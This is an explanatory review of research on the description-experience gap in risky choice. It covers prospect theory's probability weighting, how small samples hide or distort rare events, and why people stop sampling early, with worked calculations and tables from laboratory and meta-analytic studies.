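# Decisions from experience: how limited sampling and attention lead people to stop early and underweight rare events

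## Learning about a risk from experience or from a description

In what psychologists call a decision from description, people choose after reading or hearing what may happen and how likely it is, as on a medicine leaflet or in a rain forecast. In a decision from experience, they choose after seeing the outcomes themselves, one after another. Psychologists have compared the two in the laboratory since the early 2000s, and people often choose differently depending on whether the same gamble is described or experienced. This systematic difference is called the description-experience gap. It mostly concerns rare events, conventionally defined in this research as outcomes with a probability of .20 or less.

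People can judge a risk differently depending on whether they read about it or learn about it from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of parents who look up the side effects of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). A US government website listed high fever in up to 1 child in 1,000 and seizures in about 1 in 14,000. The family doctor has the same figures but has also vaccinated many children, nearly all without incident, and few doctors have seen one of the exceptions. If a rare event carries more weight for someone who has only read about it than for someone who has seen many cases without it, the parents and doctor may disagree about the vaccination even though they accept the same figures. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*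 (Barron and Ursino, 2013) gives a similar example of a patient who reads that general anaesthesia kills 5.4 people in 100,000 and an anaesthetist who doesn't understand the patient's concern.

These examples are illustrations, since both teams ran experiments with small money gambles and did not test doctors or patients. In these gambles, the experimenter sets the probabilities and so knows exactly how much a rare event should matter.

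### Expected value and the weight of a stated probability

The usual measure of a gamble is its expected value, the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability (EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ). A gamble that pays 4 with probability .8 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of .8 × 4 + .2 × 0 = 3.2. A person who went by expected value alone would choose this gamble over a sure 3, but most people who read descriptions of the two options choose the sure 3.

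Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the most influential account of why. In this theory, people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. A curve called the probability weighting function converts each probability into a decision weight. The curve lies above the true probability when the probability is small (overweighting) and below it when the probability is moderate or large (underweighting).

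Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the curve. They had 25 graduate students choose again and again between a described gamble and various sure amounts, and worked out from the choices what sum each gamble was worth to them. Take a 10% chance of $50. Its expected value is $5, but the median student treated it as worth $9. The function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to gains is

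w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with a median γ of .61.

For p = .10 this gives a weight of about .19, nearly twice the probability. The theory also assumes that the value of money grows a little more slowly than its amount (as x to the power .88). Together, these assumptions make a 10% chance of $50 worth roughly $7.40, which is less than the $9 the students' choices implied but well above the expected value of $5. Losses look similar, with the median student finding a 10% chance of losing $50 about as bad as losing $8 for certain. The same curve can thus explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

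The formula also explains why people choose a sure 3 over a .8 chance of winning 4. It gives that chance a weight of only about .61, which leaves .39 for getting nothing, almost double the real probability of .20. This makes the gamble look worse than the sure 3.

Tversky and Kahneman reported a good fit for probabilities between .05 and .95, but warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. The seizure rate in the vaccination example, 1 in 14,000, is far below that range, so the fit may not extend to it.

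### Three ways to give people experience in the laboratory

Experiments on decisions from experience use a simple device that Hertwig and Erev's 2009 review, *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, calls a "computerized money machine". The participant sees two unmarked buttons on a screen. Each button has a set of outcomes with fixed probabilities. For instance, one button might give 4 with probability .8 and otherwise 0, while the other always gives 3. The participant doesn't know the outcomes or their probabilities at the start. When the participant presses a button, the computer draws one of its outcomes at random and shows it. Researchers use three versions of the device, which differ in how a press affects the participant's earnings and in what it reveals.

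In the sampling paradigm, the participant samples outcomes from two buttons before choosing between them. They can press either button, in any order and as often as they like, and might see 4, 4, 0, 4 from one and 3, 3, 3 from the other. These draws neither earn nor cost money, but they take time and effort. When the participant feels ready, they stop and name the button they prefer, and the computer then makes one draw from it for real money.

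In the partial-feedback paradigm, the participant presses a button, sees the outcome, and gains or loses that amount, often for a hundred rounds or more. They never see what the other button would have paid. Unlike in the sampling paradigm, they must choose on each press between using the button that has looked better so far (exploitation) and learning more about the other one (exploration), which may cost them money.

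In the full-feedback paradigm, participants are still paid for their presses, but after each choice the screen shows both the outcome of the chosen button and the outcome the other button would have given. Participants learn equally about both buttons whichever one they press, so they don't have to press a button just to learn about it.

Hertwig and Erev illustrate the gap between experience and description with six problems, each a choice between a safe amount and a gamble with one rare outcome. Twenty people faced the problems in each paradigm. In all three experience paradigms, people tended to take the gamble when its good outcome was common and the safe amount when that outcome was rare. People who read descriptions of the same problems tended to do the opposite.

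In these experiments, a button that has paid 3 ten times in a row may still pay something else, and no finite number of draws can rule that out. Economists, following Frank Knight, use "risk" for situations where the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" for those where they are not. Barron and Ursino point out that most decisions from experience are made under uncertainty, while decisions from description are made under risk. A button that has always paid 3 so far is therefore a different offer from a written "3 for sure", and that difference alone could explain some of the gap between choices from experience and choices from description.

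### The experiment of 2004

The first striking result came from a 2003 partial-feedback study by Greg Barron and Ido Erev, as reported by Hertwig and colleagues. People chose repeatedly between the two buttons just described, one paying 4 with probability .8 and the other always paying 3. They chose the gamble 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same options to people in 1979, only 20% chose it. Barron and Erev's participants behaved as if they gave the rare outcome, getting nothing, less weight than its probability of .20, while Kahneman and Tversky's behaved as if they gave it more.

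Barron and Erev's participants learned the odds from outcomes, but they also chose many times, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's chose only once. Repetition alone could explain the difference in their choices, since people who expect to play a gamble many times have good reason to mind a single bad outcome less. To separate the two explanations, Hertwig and colleagues used the sampling paradigm, in which people learn from outcomes but make only one choice that counts. If repetition caused the difference, it should disappear in this paradigm.

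One hundred students at the Technion in Haifa were split into two groups of 50. The description group read the problems on a screen. The experience group were told to sample the two buttons until they felt confident enough to choose. There were six problems, all from Barron and Erev. Half of each group worked on three of them and half on the other three, so every percentage in the table below is based on 25 people. The students played out their chosen options only at the end, so no one learned from a payoff along the way. They received $4.50 for coming and 2 cents per point, so the largest possible win, 32 points, was worth 64 cents.

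In the table, the "better option" is the one with the higher expected value. If an option's stated probability is below 1, its other outcome is 0.

| Problem | Better option | Other option | Rare event | Chose better option, description | Chose better option, experience | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 with .8 | 3 for sure | getting 0 (.2) | 36% | 88% | +52 |
| 2 | 4 with .2 | 3 with .25 | winning 4 (.2) | 64% | 44% | −20 |
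| 3 | lose 3 for sure | lose 32 with .1 | losing 32 (.1) | 64% | 28% | −36 |
| 4 | lose 3 for sure | lose 4 with .8 | losing 0 (.2) | 28% | 56% | +28 |
| 5 | 32 with .1 | 3 for sure | winning 32 (.1) | 48% | 20% | −28 |
| 6 | 32 with .025 | 3 with .25 | winning 32 (.025) | 64% | 12% | −52 |

The six differences average 36 percentage points, ignoring sign. All are in the direction expected if rare events counted for less in the experience group, and five are statistically significant. The exception is Problem 2, where the 20-point difference equals five people out of 25.

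Experience had no consistent effect on whether people chose the option with the higher expected value. It helped in Problems 1 and 4 and hurt in the other four. It also did not make people more willing to gamble in general. Problems 1 and 5 both offered a choice between a gamble worth 3.2 on average and a sure 3, yet 88% of the experience group took the gamble in Problem 1 and only 20% took it in Problem 5. The important difference is that the rare event is the bad outcome in Problem 1 and the good outcome in Problem 5. Losses showed the same pattern. In the experience group, 72% risked a rare loss of 32 to avoid a sure loss of 3, but only 44% gambled when the rare event was escaping without any loss.

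The description group fits prospect theory less closely. In Problem 5, the theory predicts that most people will take the long shot at 32, but 12 of 25 did, just short of a majority. The group was small, and earlier studies had usually found a majority.

The pattern persisted when people made only a single choice. Across the six problems, the experience group's choice percentages correlated at .93 with those Barron and Erev had found under repeated choice. Six problems are few for a correlation, but one this high is hard to reconcile with the idea that repeated choosing produced the earlier result.

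### How large the gap is across studies

The 36-point average comes from 25 people per cell, so it is worth checking against more data. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) is the most thorough check. Wulff and colleagues searched for every study that used the sampling paradigm, asked the researchers for their raw data, and obtained 80 data sets. In these, 4,400 people made 45,239 decisions from experience and 2,208 people made 31,353 decisions from description. To estimate the gap, they used only data from studies that had comparable description and experience conditions, let people stop sampling when they liked, and were not designed to shrink the gap.

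They measured the gap in two ways, because earlier studies had used both. For the rare-event measure, they looked at the rarest outcome in each problem. If that outcome was good, the gap was how much less often people chose its option from experience than from description; if it was bad, they reversed the sign. For the prospect-theory measure, they calculated which option cumulative prospect theory (the 1992 version, usually with Tversky and Kahneman's own parameters) predicts people will choose in each problem, then compared how many choices matched the prediction in the two conditions. Those parameters imply that people overweight rare events, so fewer matches from experience indicate a gap. The two measures' predictions agreed for only 67% of the decisions from experience.

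The average gap was 9.7 percentage points on the rare-event measure, with 21 of 33 data sets in the expected direction, and 13.4 points on the prospect-theory measure, with 29 of 35 in the expected direction. Wulff and colleagues found slight signs of publication bias, but correcting for it did not change the outcome. Whether participants' pay depended on their choices made no detectable difference either, which makes the small size of the 64-cent jackpot less of a concern. The gap shrank as people worked through more problems.

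So the gap is real, but on average it is a good deal smaller than 36 points. Much depends on the kind of problem:

| Problem type | Rare-event measure | Prospect-theory measure |
|---|---|---|
| One safe option, one risky | 19.7 points | 20.1 points |
| Two risky options | 2.1 points | 7.5 points |
| All problems | 9.7 points | 13.4 points |

When one option was safe, the gap was about 20 points on either measure. When both were risky, it was close to zero on the rare-event measure and small on the prospect-theory measure. Wulff and colleagues suggest that the measures differ here because problems with two risky options often contain two unlikely outcomes, such as 4 with probability .2 against 3 with probability .25, and the rare-event measure counts only the rarer one. Hertwig and Wulff (2021) later summarized the meta-analysis in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of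 Risk* and gave slightly different figures of 18.7 points with a safe option and 7 without.

The overall averages therefore depend heavily on which problems researchers used. Most studies offered a choice between a safe option and a risky one, but only 28% of the choices in this analysis were of that type, because two large studies from 2016 contributed more than half of all the choices between two risky options. Among problems with a safe option, the gap on the rare-event measure was larger for rarer events, at 23.5 points for those with a probability of up to about .15 and 17.1 points for the rest.

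The 2004 results look large even against these figures. The two problems in that experiment without a safe option had gaps of 20 and 52 points, and later data do not support treating those gaps as typical. For a choice between a safe option and a risky one, 20 points is the better figure. Many everyday decisions about risk have roughly that form, with a choice between leaving things as they are and doing something that will probably turn out fine.

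### What "underweighting" refers to

When researchers say that people in these experiments underweight rare events, they are describing what people choose, not what they believe. People choose as if the event had less influence than its probability warrants, which Hertwig and Wulff call an "as-if" sense of underweighting. Kahneman and Tversky likewise inferred prospect theory's decision weights from people's choices; no one in their experiments reported a weight.

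They add that the probability is the true one, set by the experimenter, not how often a given person saw the event, so "underweighting" covers quite different cases. In Problem 3, most people who read about the 10% chance of losing 32 paid the sure 3 to avoid it, while most who had sampled took the chance. One of those samplers may have drawn only zeros, never seen the loss, and sensibly preferred a button that seemed to cost nothing. Another may have seen the loss in one draw out of ten, been able to say so if asked, and taken the chance anyway. Both count as underweighting the loss, but only the second gave it less weight than their own draws supported. Telling the two apart requires looking at what each person drew before stopping, because the choice percentages alone don't show it.

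## How a small sample hides a rare event

The simplest way for a sample to mislead is to leave the rare event out. Suppose a button gives 32 with probability .1 and otherwise 0. Each press has a .9 chance of showing a 0. The presses are independent, so the chance of two zeros in a row is .9 × .9 = .81, and each further press multiplies it by .9 again. In general, someone who draws n times from an option misses an event of probability p with probability

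P(never seen) = (1 − p)^n.

About 48% (.9⁷) of people who press this button seven times see only zeros, so to them it looks just like a button that never pays. Even after ten presses, 35% of people have not seen a 32.

To find how many draws give a 95% chance of at least one sighting, set (1 − p)^n to .05 and solve for n:

| Probability of the event | Never seen in 7 draws | Never seen in 20 draws | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
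|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | 21% | 1% | 14 |
| .1 | 48% | 12% | 29 |
| .025 | 84% | 60% | 119 |
| .01 | 93% | 82% | 299 |
| .001 | 99% | 98% | 2,995 |

The last column is always close to 3/p, so an event ten times rarer takes about ten times as many draws. If the vaccine side effect has a rate of 1 in 14,000, a doctor would need to vaccinate about 42,000 children to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one seizure. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of having seen none.

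Medical researchers use the same arithmetic in reverse to work out how large a risk could still be when nobody in a trial has had a given side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for small trials. For larger trials, a shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the side effect's probability at 3/n when none of n patients had it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and cautions that seeing no cases does not show that a treatment is free of the effect. By the exact formula, the upper limit for a button that has given seven zeros in a row is a payout on 35% of presses. But medical researchers usually know which side effect they are worried about, while someone at an unmarked button has no reason to work out an upper limit for a prize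 of 32 they have never heard of.

### Too few sightings for most, too many for some

People who do see the rare event may still see it at the wrong rate. The difference between how often an outcome occurred in a person's sample and its true probability is called sampling error. With rare events, this error is lopsided. The number of sightings in n draws follows the binomial distribution, whose skewness is

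(1 − 2p) / √(np(1 − p)).

A symmetrical distribution has a skewness of zero. Positive skewness means the results bunch at the low end, with a long tail of high ones. It occurs whenever p is below .5, and it grows as the event gets rarer or the sample smaller. At p = .1, the skewness is about 1.0 for seven draws, 0.6 for 20 and 0.3 for 100.

Hertwig and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option with an event of probability .1. The expected number of sightings is two. The binomial distribution gives:

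| Times seen | People | Frequency in their sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | 0% |
| 1 | 270 | 5% |
| 2 | 285 | 10% |
| 3 | 190 | 15% |
| 4 | 90 | 20% |
| 5 or more | 43 | 25% or more |

So 39% of people see the event too seldom, 29% exactly as often as expected and 32% too often.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues point out in *The Role of Information Sampling in Risky Choice*, a later chapter on the 2004 experiment, that the sample frequency is still right on average. The 392 people who see the rare event too few times are short by about 513 sightings in total. The 323 who see it too many times are over by the same total, because some of them are over by a lot.

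Wulff and colleagues make a stronger claim, that with any finite sample most people will see a rare outcome less often than expected. This tendency is real, but it doesn't hold for every number of draws, as the 39% shows. At seven draws, the expected number of sightings is 0.7, so even one sighting exceeds it, and slightly more people are above the expected number (52%) than below it (48%). Which group is larger changes as the number of draws rises, because people can only see an event a whole number of times. Averaged over sample sizes from one to 20, 56% see an event of probability .1 less often than expected and 40% see it more often.

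### Why a correct average does not help

If the 1,000 people pooled their draws, they would have 20,000 outcomes and a very good estimate of the probability. But each person chooses based only on their own 20. Suppose the other button always pays 3, and everyone picks the button with the higher average in their own sample. The 392 people who saw the 32 once or not at all have an average of 1.6 or 0 for the gamble, so they take the 3. Everyone else has an average of at least 3.2 and takes the gamble. So 39% turn down the option with the higher expected value, even though they remember every outcome and calculate correctly.

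The people who saw too many 32s can't make up for this. Someone who saw five of them got an average of 8, which is far too high, but still makes only one choice, the same one as a person who saw two. The errors therefore cancel out in the average of the samples but not in the choices.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, analyze a more extreme case, Problem 6 of the 2004 experiment. One button paid 32 with probability .025 and the other paid 3 with probability .25. If 100 people draw eight times from each button, about 82 will see only zeros from the first and about 10 will see only zeros from the second. About 73 will therefore see what looks like a choice between nothing and a chance of 3. They will presumably choose the chance of 3, which counts as underweighting the 32. Fox and Hadar therefore call sampling error a statistical phenomenon,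 not a psychological one. The arithmetic supports them, but the participants decided for themselves how many draws to make.

### What people saw in the 2004 experiment

Participants in the 2004 experiment drew a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times from each button. The table shows how many of the 25 people in each problem never saw the rare event, and how many the formula predicts would have missed it if everyone had drawn exactly seven times from the button that contained it.

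| Problem | Rare event | Predicted never to see it | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | getting 0 (.2) | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | winning 4 (.2) | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | losing 32 (.1) | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | losing 0 (.2) | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | winning 32 (.1) | 12 | 17 |
| 6 | winning 32 (.025) | 21 | 19 |
| All | | 40% | 44% |

The overall figures are close, but in Problem 5 about 70% of people never saw the 32, compared with the 48% expected with seven draws. The counts in the table come from the later chapter, which reports that 17 people missed it. The original article reports 18, which is still about 70%.

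Unequal sample sizes could explain some of this. Seven draws was only the median, and drawing a few times less raises the chance of missing the 32 by more than drawing a few times more lowers it. If one person draws twice and another 12 times, they average seven draws, but their chances of missing the 32 are 81% and 28%. These average 55%, compared with 48% for someone who draws seven times. With a median of seven, unequal sample sizes could raise the prediction to at most about 17 people without a 32, and that would require 12 of the 25 people to draw only once and the other 13 exactly seven times. A more ordinary spread, with some people well above seven, would bring the prediction back to around 12. Luck probably played a part too. If all 25 had drawn seven times, 17 or more would miss the 32 about 3% of the time, which is unusual but not astonishing for one problem out of six. In Problem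 3, where the rare event had the same probability, slightly fewer people than predicted missed it.

The effect of unequal samples is easier to see in a replication by Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), reported in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*. They gave the same six problems to students in Basel, who drew a median of only 11 times. The middle half of the samples ranged from 5 to 20 draws, and in 50% of trials people never saw the rare event. In a further experiment, everyone had to draw 100 times but could divide the draws between the two buttons as they liked. The rare event was missing from 10% of samples, compared with about 5% if everyone had split their draws evenly.

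In 2004, Hertwig and colleagues found that 78% of participants either never saw the rare event or saw it less often than expected. This is more than the binomial distribution can easily account for. In Problems 1 and 4, where the rare event had a probability of .2, 49 of 50 people saw it less often than expected. With any fixed number of draws above one, that share should be no higher than 66%. People may have decided when to stop based on what they had just seen, which would break the assumption of a fixed sample. In the Basel replication, the overall share was 61%, which is less surprising than 78%.

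### Choices that follow the sample

People mostly chose in line with what they had seen. Hertwig and colleagues calculated which button had paid more on average in each participant's own sample, and 74% of choices went to that button. But fewer than half of the choices went to the button that was better according to the true probabilities.

The original article also split the choices by how often people had seen the rare event. When it was a good outcome, such as winning 32, people chose the option containing it 23% of the time if they had seen it less often than expected, and 58% of the time otherwise. When it was a bad outcome, they chose that option 92% of the time if they had seen it too seldom and 50% otherwise. Combining these counts with those in the later chapter separates the people who never saw the event from those who saw it too seldom:

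| Chose the option with the rare event | Never saw it | Saw it, but too seldom | Saw it as often as expected or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good rare event | 2 of 45 (4%) | 17 of 36 (47%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| Bad rare event | 21 of 21 (100%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |

When the rare event was good, choices differed most between people who had never seen it and people who had seen it at least once. People who had seen it slightly less often than expected were almost as likely to choose its option as people who had seen it often. The numbers are small, however, and most of the people in the middle column come from Problems 1 and 4, so the columns also differ in which problems they contain.

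The split was only partly random. The computer drew the outcomes at random, which makes it likely that the sample influenced the choice. But people decided for themselves when to stop, so those who saw a rare event may have been more patient to begin with.

Sharma, Debnath and Dutt (2018), in *Influence of an Intermediate Option on the Description-Experience Gap and Information Search*, repeated this analysis with imaginary investments. In one problem, the risky investment multiplied the money by 3.28 with probability .1 and otherwise by 0.88, while the safe one multiplied it by 1.1. Of the 24 people who saw the high return less often than expected, 3 chose the risky investment, as did 1 of the other 6, so seeing the high return often enough made little visible difference. In a second problem, the rare event was a loss with probability .2. Of the 20 people who saw the loss less often than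 expected, 16 took the risk, compared with 3 of the other 10, which matches the pattern from 2004. The comparison groups had only 6 and 10 people, so neither result is strong evidence by itself.

### Sampling error across 55 studies

The far larger 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues examined 40,246 choices from 55 data sets in which people decided for themselves when to stop sampling. The median sample was 20 draws overall, 14 for problems with a safe option and 22 for problems with two risky options. In 36% of trials, people missed at least one possible outcome. Since most options had no more than two outcomes, missing one usually made a gamble look like a sure thing.

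That 36% is lower than the 44% and 50% in the two smaller experiments, where people drew less. Sample sizes in the pool also varied widely. Spektor and Wulff (2024), in *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty*, analysed more than 1,000,000 draws from the same 55 studies, a mean of roughly 25 or more per choice. The mean is higher than the median of 20 because a minority of people drew a great deal. The typical person is therefore more likely to miss a rare event than you would expect from the mean.

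Wulff and colleagues also report that the sampled frequencies matched the true probabilities in only 1% of cases. An exact match is often impossible, since nobody can see an event exactly 10% of the time in 14 draws, so the direction of the errors is more informative. The median sampled frequency was below the true probability for rare outcomes, about right for outcomes of intermediate probability, and too high for very common ones.

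## Why people stop sampling early

In the studies that Wulff and colleagues pooled, the median search ended after 20 draws across both buttons, or 14 when one option was safe, although another draw would have taken only a few seconds. Hertwig and Pleskac (2010) report in *Decisions from experience* that 14 of the 88 people who learned by sampling in one experiment drew exactly once from each button in all 12 problems, the minimum the program allowed. The Basel replication of the 2004 experiment had no such minimum, and people there never tried one or both buttons in 36 of 264 trials. After interviewing the participants, Hau and colleagues attributed this to the low pay.

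### Time, effort and small stakes

Low pay is also the simplest explanation for small samples in general. People who keep drawing give up time they could spend on something else, and the money at stake was tiny. In Basel, a point was worth about 4 US cents. One participant, offered an 80% chance of 4 points or a sure 3, drew four 3s from the safe button and two 4s and a 0 from the other. The averages were 3 and 2.67, a difference worth 1.3 cents. Hau and colleagues argue that a person in this position may reasonably think another draw isn't worthwhile. The true difference was even smaller, 0.2 points or less than a cent, though the participant couldn't know that.

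If low stakes cause small samples, higher stakes should produce larger ones. Hau and colleagues ran a second experiment with 39 students at ten times the pay. The median rose from 11 draws to 33, and individual samples ranged from 2 to 226. The share of trials in which people never saw the rare event fell from 50% to 25%. Pay may not explain all of this change, because the two pay levels came from separate experiments, and the second also asked people after each problem which outcomes they had seen and how often. People who expected those questions had a reason to keep sampling regardless of pay. In Wulff and colleagues' pool, studies that paid people according to their choices did not get significantly more draws than studies that didn't, but those studies also differed in many other ways.

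*The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* (Kopsacheilis, 2017) reports unusually large samples. In Nottingham, 79 people drew coloured cards from one virtual deck at a time and then valued a gamble that depended on the colours. They drew a median of 30 cards per deck, about four times the usual number per option. The program imposed no delay between cards, and the gambles paid up to £16, but participants also knew that each deck held two colours, so they could look for both. Time and money probably affect how long people search, but this experiment does not show by how much.

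### Working memory

People may also stop when they can't hold any more outcomes in mind. Seven draws per button is close to a common estimate of how many items short-term memory can hold. A 2008 study by Rakow and colleagues, which Wulff and colleagues include in their review, supported this idea with a correlation of .38 between the number of draws and digit span, the longest string of digits a person can repeat.

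Later studies found weaker correlations. Wulff and colleagues list four further correlations of .04, −.19, .13 and .19 from studies that used a different memory test. Kopsacheilis used digit span again and found correlations of .13 in one group and .22 in another, neither significant. Each group had only about 40 people, so a true correlation of .38 would reach significance only about two times in three. Still, all six later values are well below .38.

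Kopsacheilis also tested more directly whether limited memory makes people stop early. Half of the people who sampled were given a history table that listed every card they had drawn, which they could see when they valued the gamble. If memory were the limit, they should have drawn many more cards than the others. They drew a median of 30, compared with 28 without the table, and the difference was not significant. But the table did affect when some people stopped. It had room for 57 cards, and many people stopped at exactly 57.

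### How small samples exaggerate differences

Small samples tend to make two options look further apart than they are, which Hertwig and Pleskac call the amplification effect. They proposed that this makes the choice feel easy, so people may see no need to keep sampling.

Take again the choice between 32 with probability .1 and a sure 3, where the true difference in expected value is 0.2. Someone who draws seven times from each button and sees only zeros from the gamble has averages of 0 and 3. The difference is now 3, or 15 times the true one, and it favours the wrong button. This isn't an unlucky exception, as the full set of possibilities shows:

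| Times 32 appears in seven draws | Chance | Average of the gamble | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0 | 3.0 in favour of the sure 3 |
| 1 | 37% | 4.6 | 1.6 in favour of the gamble |
| 2 | 12% | 9.1 | 6.1 in favour of the gamble |
| 3 or more | 3% | 13.7 or more | 10.7 or more in favour of the gamble |

With seven draws, nobody can see a difference as small as 0.2. The smallest difference anyone can see is about 1.6, nearly eight times as large, and the average is 3.07.

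Hertwig and Pleskac give a short proof that the average apparent difference can never be smaller than the true one. Let A be the better option and B the worse, and let D be the sample average of A minus the sample average of B. Sample averages are correct on average, so the mean of D over all possible samples is the true difference. The mean can be split into samples that favour A and samples that favour B:

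E(D) = P(D ≥ 0) × E(D | D ≥ 0) + P(D < 0) × E(D | D < 0) = EV(A) − EV(B).

The second term is negative, because it comes from samples in which the worse option looks better. But a person at the buttons doesn't know which option is really better. They see only how far apart the two averages are, which is D without its sign. Removing the sign turns the negative term into a positive one:

E(|D|) = P(D ≥ 0) × E(D | D ≥ 0) − P(D < 0) × E(D | D < 0).

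Subtracting the first line from the second gives the size of the exaggeration:

E(|D|) − [EV(A) − EV(B)] = 2 × P(D < 0) × E(|D| given D < 0).

The exaggeration is twice the chance of a misleading sample (one that favours the worse option), multiplied by the average apparent difference in such samples. In the example, this is 2 × .478 × 3 = 2.87, and adding the true difference of 0.2 gives 3.07. If no sample could mislead, there would be no exaggeration. Larger samples, a larger true difference and less variable outcomes reduce the exaggeration by making misleading samples rarer or milder.

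### How large the effect is

In the 2004 experiment, the apparent difference was larger than the true one in 81% of choices, on average by a factor of 10.8. In the 2008 study by Rakow and colleagues, the median apparent difference was 2 and the median true difference was 0.125, a factor of 16. These factors are large partly because researchers tend to use problems in which the two options are almost equally good. When the true difference is 0.2, almost any sampling error is many times larger.

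Hertwig and Pleskac also simulated 1,000 pairs of random gambles, each with one outcome of 0 and another between 0 and 100. The true difference averaged 15.2. The apparent difference averaged 23.1 with two draws per option and 17.2 with ten, and by 25 draws the exaggeration had almost disappeared. At the usual seven draws or so, the apparent difference is therefore between 13% and 52% too large, a real distortion but far smaller than a factor of ten. Wulff and colleagues' data show an exaggeration between these two sizes. As a share of the larger average, the median difference was about 40% in people's samples, compared with 19% in the described problems.

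Hertwig and Pleskac think the effect may also help explain an older finding about cars. Researchers asked people whether a Volvo or a Saab was less likely to need troublesome repairs. A consumer magazine's experts and readers rated both cars as very sound, with the Volvo slightly ahead. Of three friends who each owned one of the cars, the two Saab owners had had no major problems, while the Volvo owner had sold the car as junk. Most people relied more on the three friends. The friends' experience made the choice look much clearer than the large survey did, but it favored the Saab, which had the slightly worse record.

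### Whether an easy choice makes people stop

Amplification shortens the search only if people care more about how large a difference is than about how well supported it is. Hertwig and Pleskac borrow Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky's distinction between the strength and weight of evidence. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, that 80% is the strength of the evidence that it is biased. The weight depends on the number of tosses, and is much greater for 50 than for five. For the buttons, strength is the difference between the two averages, and weight is the reliability of that difference, which statisticians measure by its standard error. Hertwig and Pleskac suggest that people attend mostly to strength and stop once the difference seems large enough. Formal models of stopping use a similar threshold.

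Even a person who tried to judge how reliable their sample was could go wrong. Someone who has drawn seven 0s from one button and seven 3s from the other has seen no variation in either, so the standard error calculated from those draws is zero. The evidence looks strong and reliable, and the small number of draws is the only sign that it may not be.

To test the account, Hertwig and Pleskac divided 265 students into three groups. One group read descriptions with the true probabilities. Another sampled. Each member of the third group read a description of what one of the samplers had seen, so if the sampler had seen a 32 once in ten draws, the partner read about a 10% chance of 32. Everyone rated how difficult each choice was, from 1 (extremely easy) to 6 (extremely difficult). The median ratings were:

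| Group | All | Samples of 12 draws or fewer | Samples of more than 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the true probabilities | 3 | – | – |
| Sampled | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Read a partner's sample | 1 | 1 | 2 |

People who drew less found the choice easier. The partners, who did no sampling, also found it easier when the numbers came from a small sample, so something in the numbers must have made the difference. This is evidence against the explanation that easy-going people simply draw less. Samplers who drew less also agreed with one another more. In 9 of the 12 problems, the split between the two options was further from 50–50 among people with small samples, on average by 6 percentage points, though this result fell just short of significance (p = .07).

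The experiment supports the claim that small samples make choices easier. It doesn't show that ease makes people stop, because people gave their ratings after choosing and the experiment didn't vary how easy the choice looked during the search. Some of the ease may also come from missing outcomes. Wulff and colleagues point out that when a sampler never saw the 32, their partner reads a choice between a sure 0 and a sure 3, which is an easy decision.

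Other findings count against the idea that large differences end the search. In *Observed Variability and Values Matter*, Mehlhorn, Ben-Asher and colleagues (2013) varied the true difference between the options. A larger difference made people's samples more likely to favour the better option, but it did not change how they searched. In Wulff and colleagues' pool, people choosing between a safe and a risky option drew slightly more samples when the expected values were further apart, by about one draw per standard deviation. People choosing between two risky options drew slightly fewer, by about 0.3. These results give the idea little support, but they don't refute it, because the true differences only roughly match what people saw in their samples.

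Hertwig and Pleskac themselves point out that the apparent difference between the options is largest in the smallest samples. If people stopped only because the options looked far apart, most should stop after two draws per button or fewer, but the typical person draws about seven times. People must therefore also give some weight to the amount of evidence. Hertwig and Pleskac suggest that each further draw improves accuracy by less than the one before, while the demands on time and memory grow, until another draw is no longer worth it. This is plausible, but it would fit three draws or thirty just as well, because they don't measure those demands separately.

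### What makes people draw more or less

Many studies have looked for conditions that change the number of draws. Wulff and colleagues collected the results, including these:

| Comparison | Draws |
|---|---|
| With a competitor / without | 1 / 18 |
| Happy / fearful, first experiment | 28 / 45 |
| Happy / fearful, second experiment | 6 / 45 |
| 2 options / 32 options | 5 / 34 |
| 2 options / 8 options | 41 / 113 |
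| 30th problem / first problem | 9.1 / 25.5 |
| Low numeracy / high numeracy | 15 / 23 |
| Short-run goal / long-run goal | 23 / 34 |

Competition has by far the largest relative effect. People who otherwise drew 18 times drew once when they had a rival, presumably because a rival can take the better option while they are still looking. Of everything in the table, competition comes closest to a direct penalty for waiting.

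When people have more options, they make more draws in total but fewer from each option. They drew about once from each of 32 options, compared with two or three times from each when there were only two. In *The role of cognitive abilities in decisions from experience*, Frey, Mata and Hertwig (2015) found that draws per option fell from about 20 to 14 when there were eight options. They also found that differences between younger and older adults emerged as the number of options grew.

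People also search a little longer when they may lose money. In *How choice ecology influences search in decisions from experience*, Lejarraga, Hertwig and Gonzalez (2012) compared problems that differed only in whether the amounts were gains or losses, such as winning or losing 32 with probability .1. People drew more in the loss version in 12 of 15 comparisons, and the average increase across all 15 was 2.5 draws, or 25%. In a separate data set of 120 problems, the median was 11.3 draws for losses and 8.8 for gains. Wulff and colleagues found a similar difference of just under two draws.

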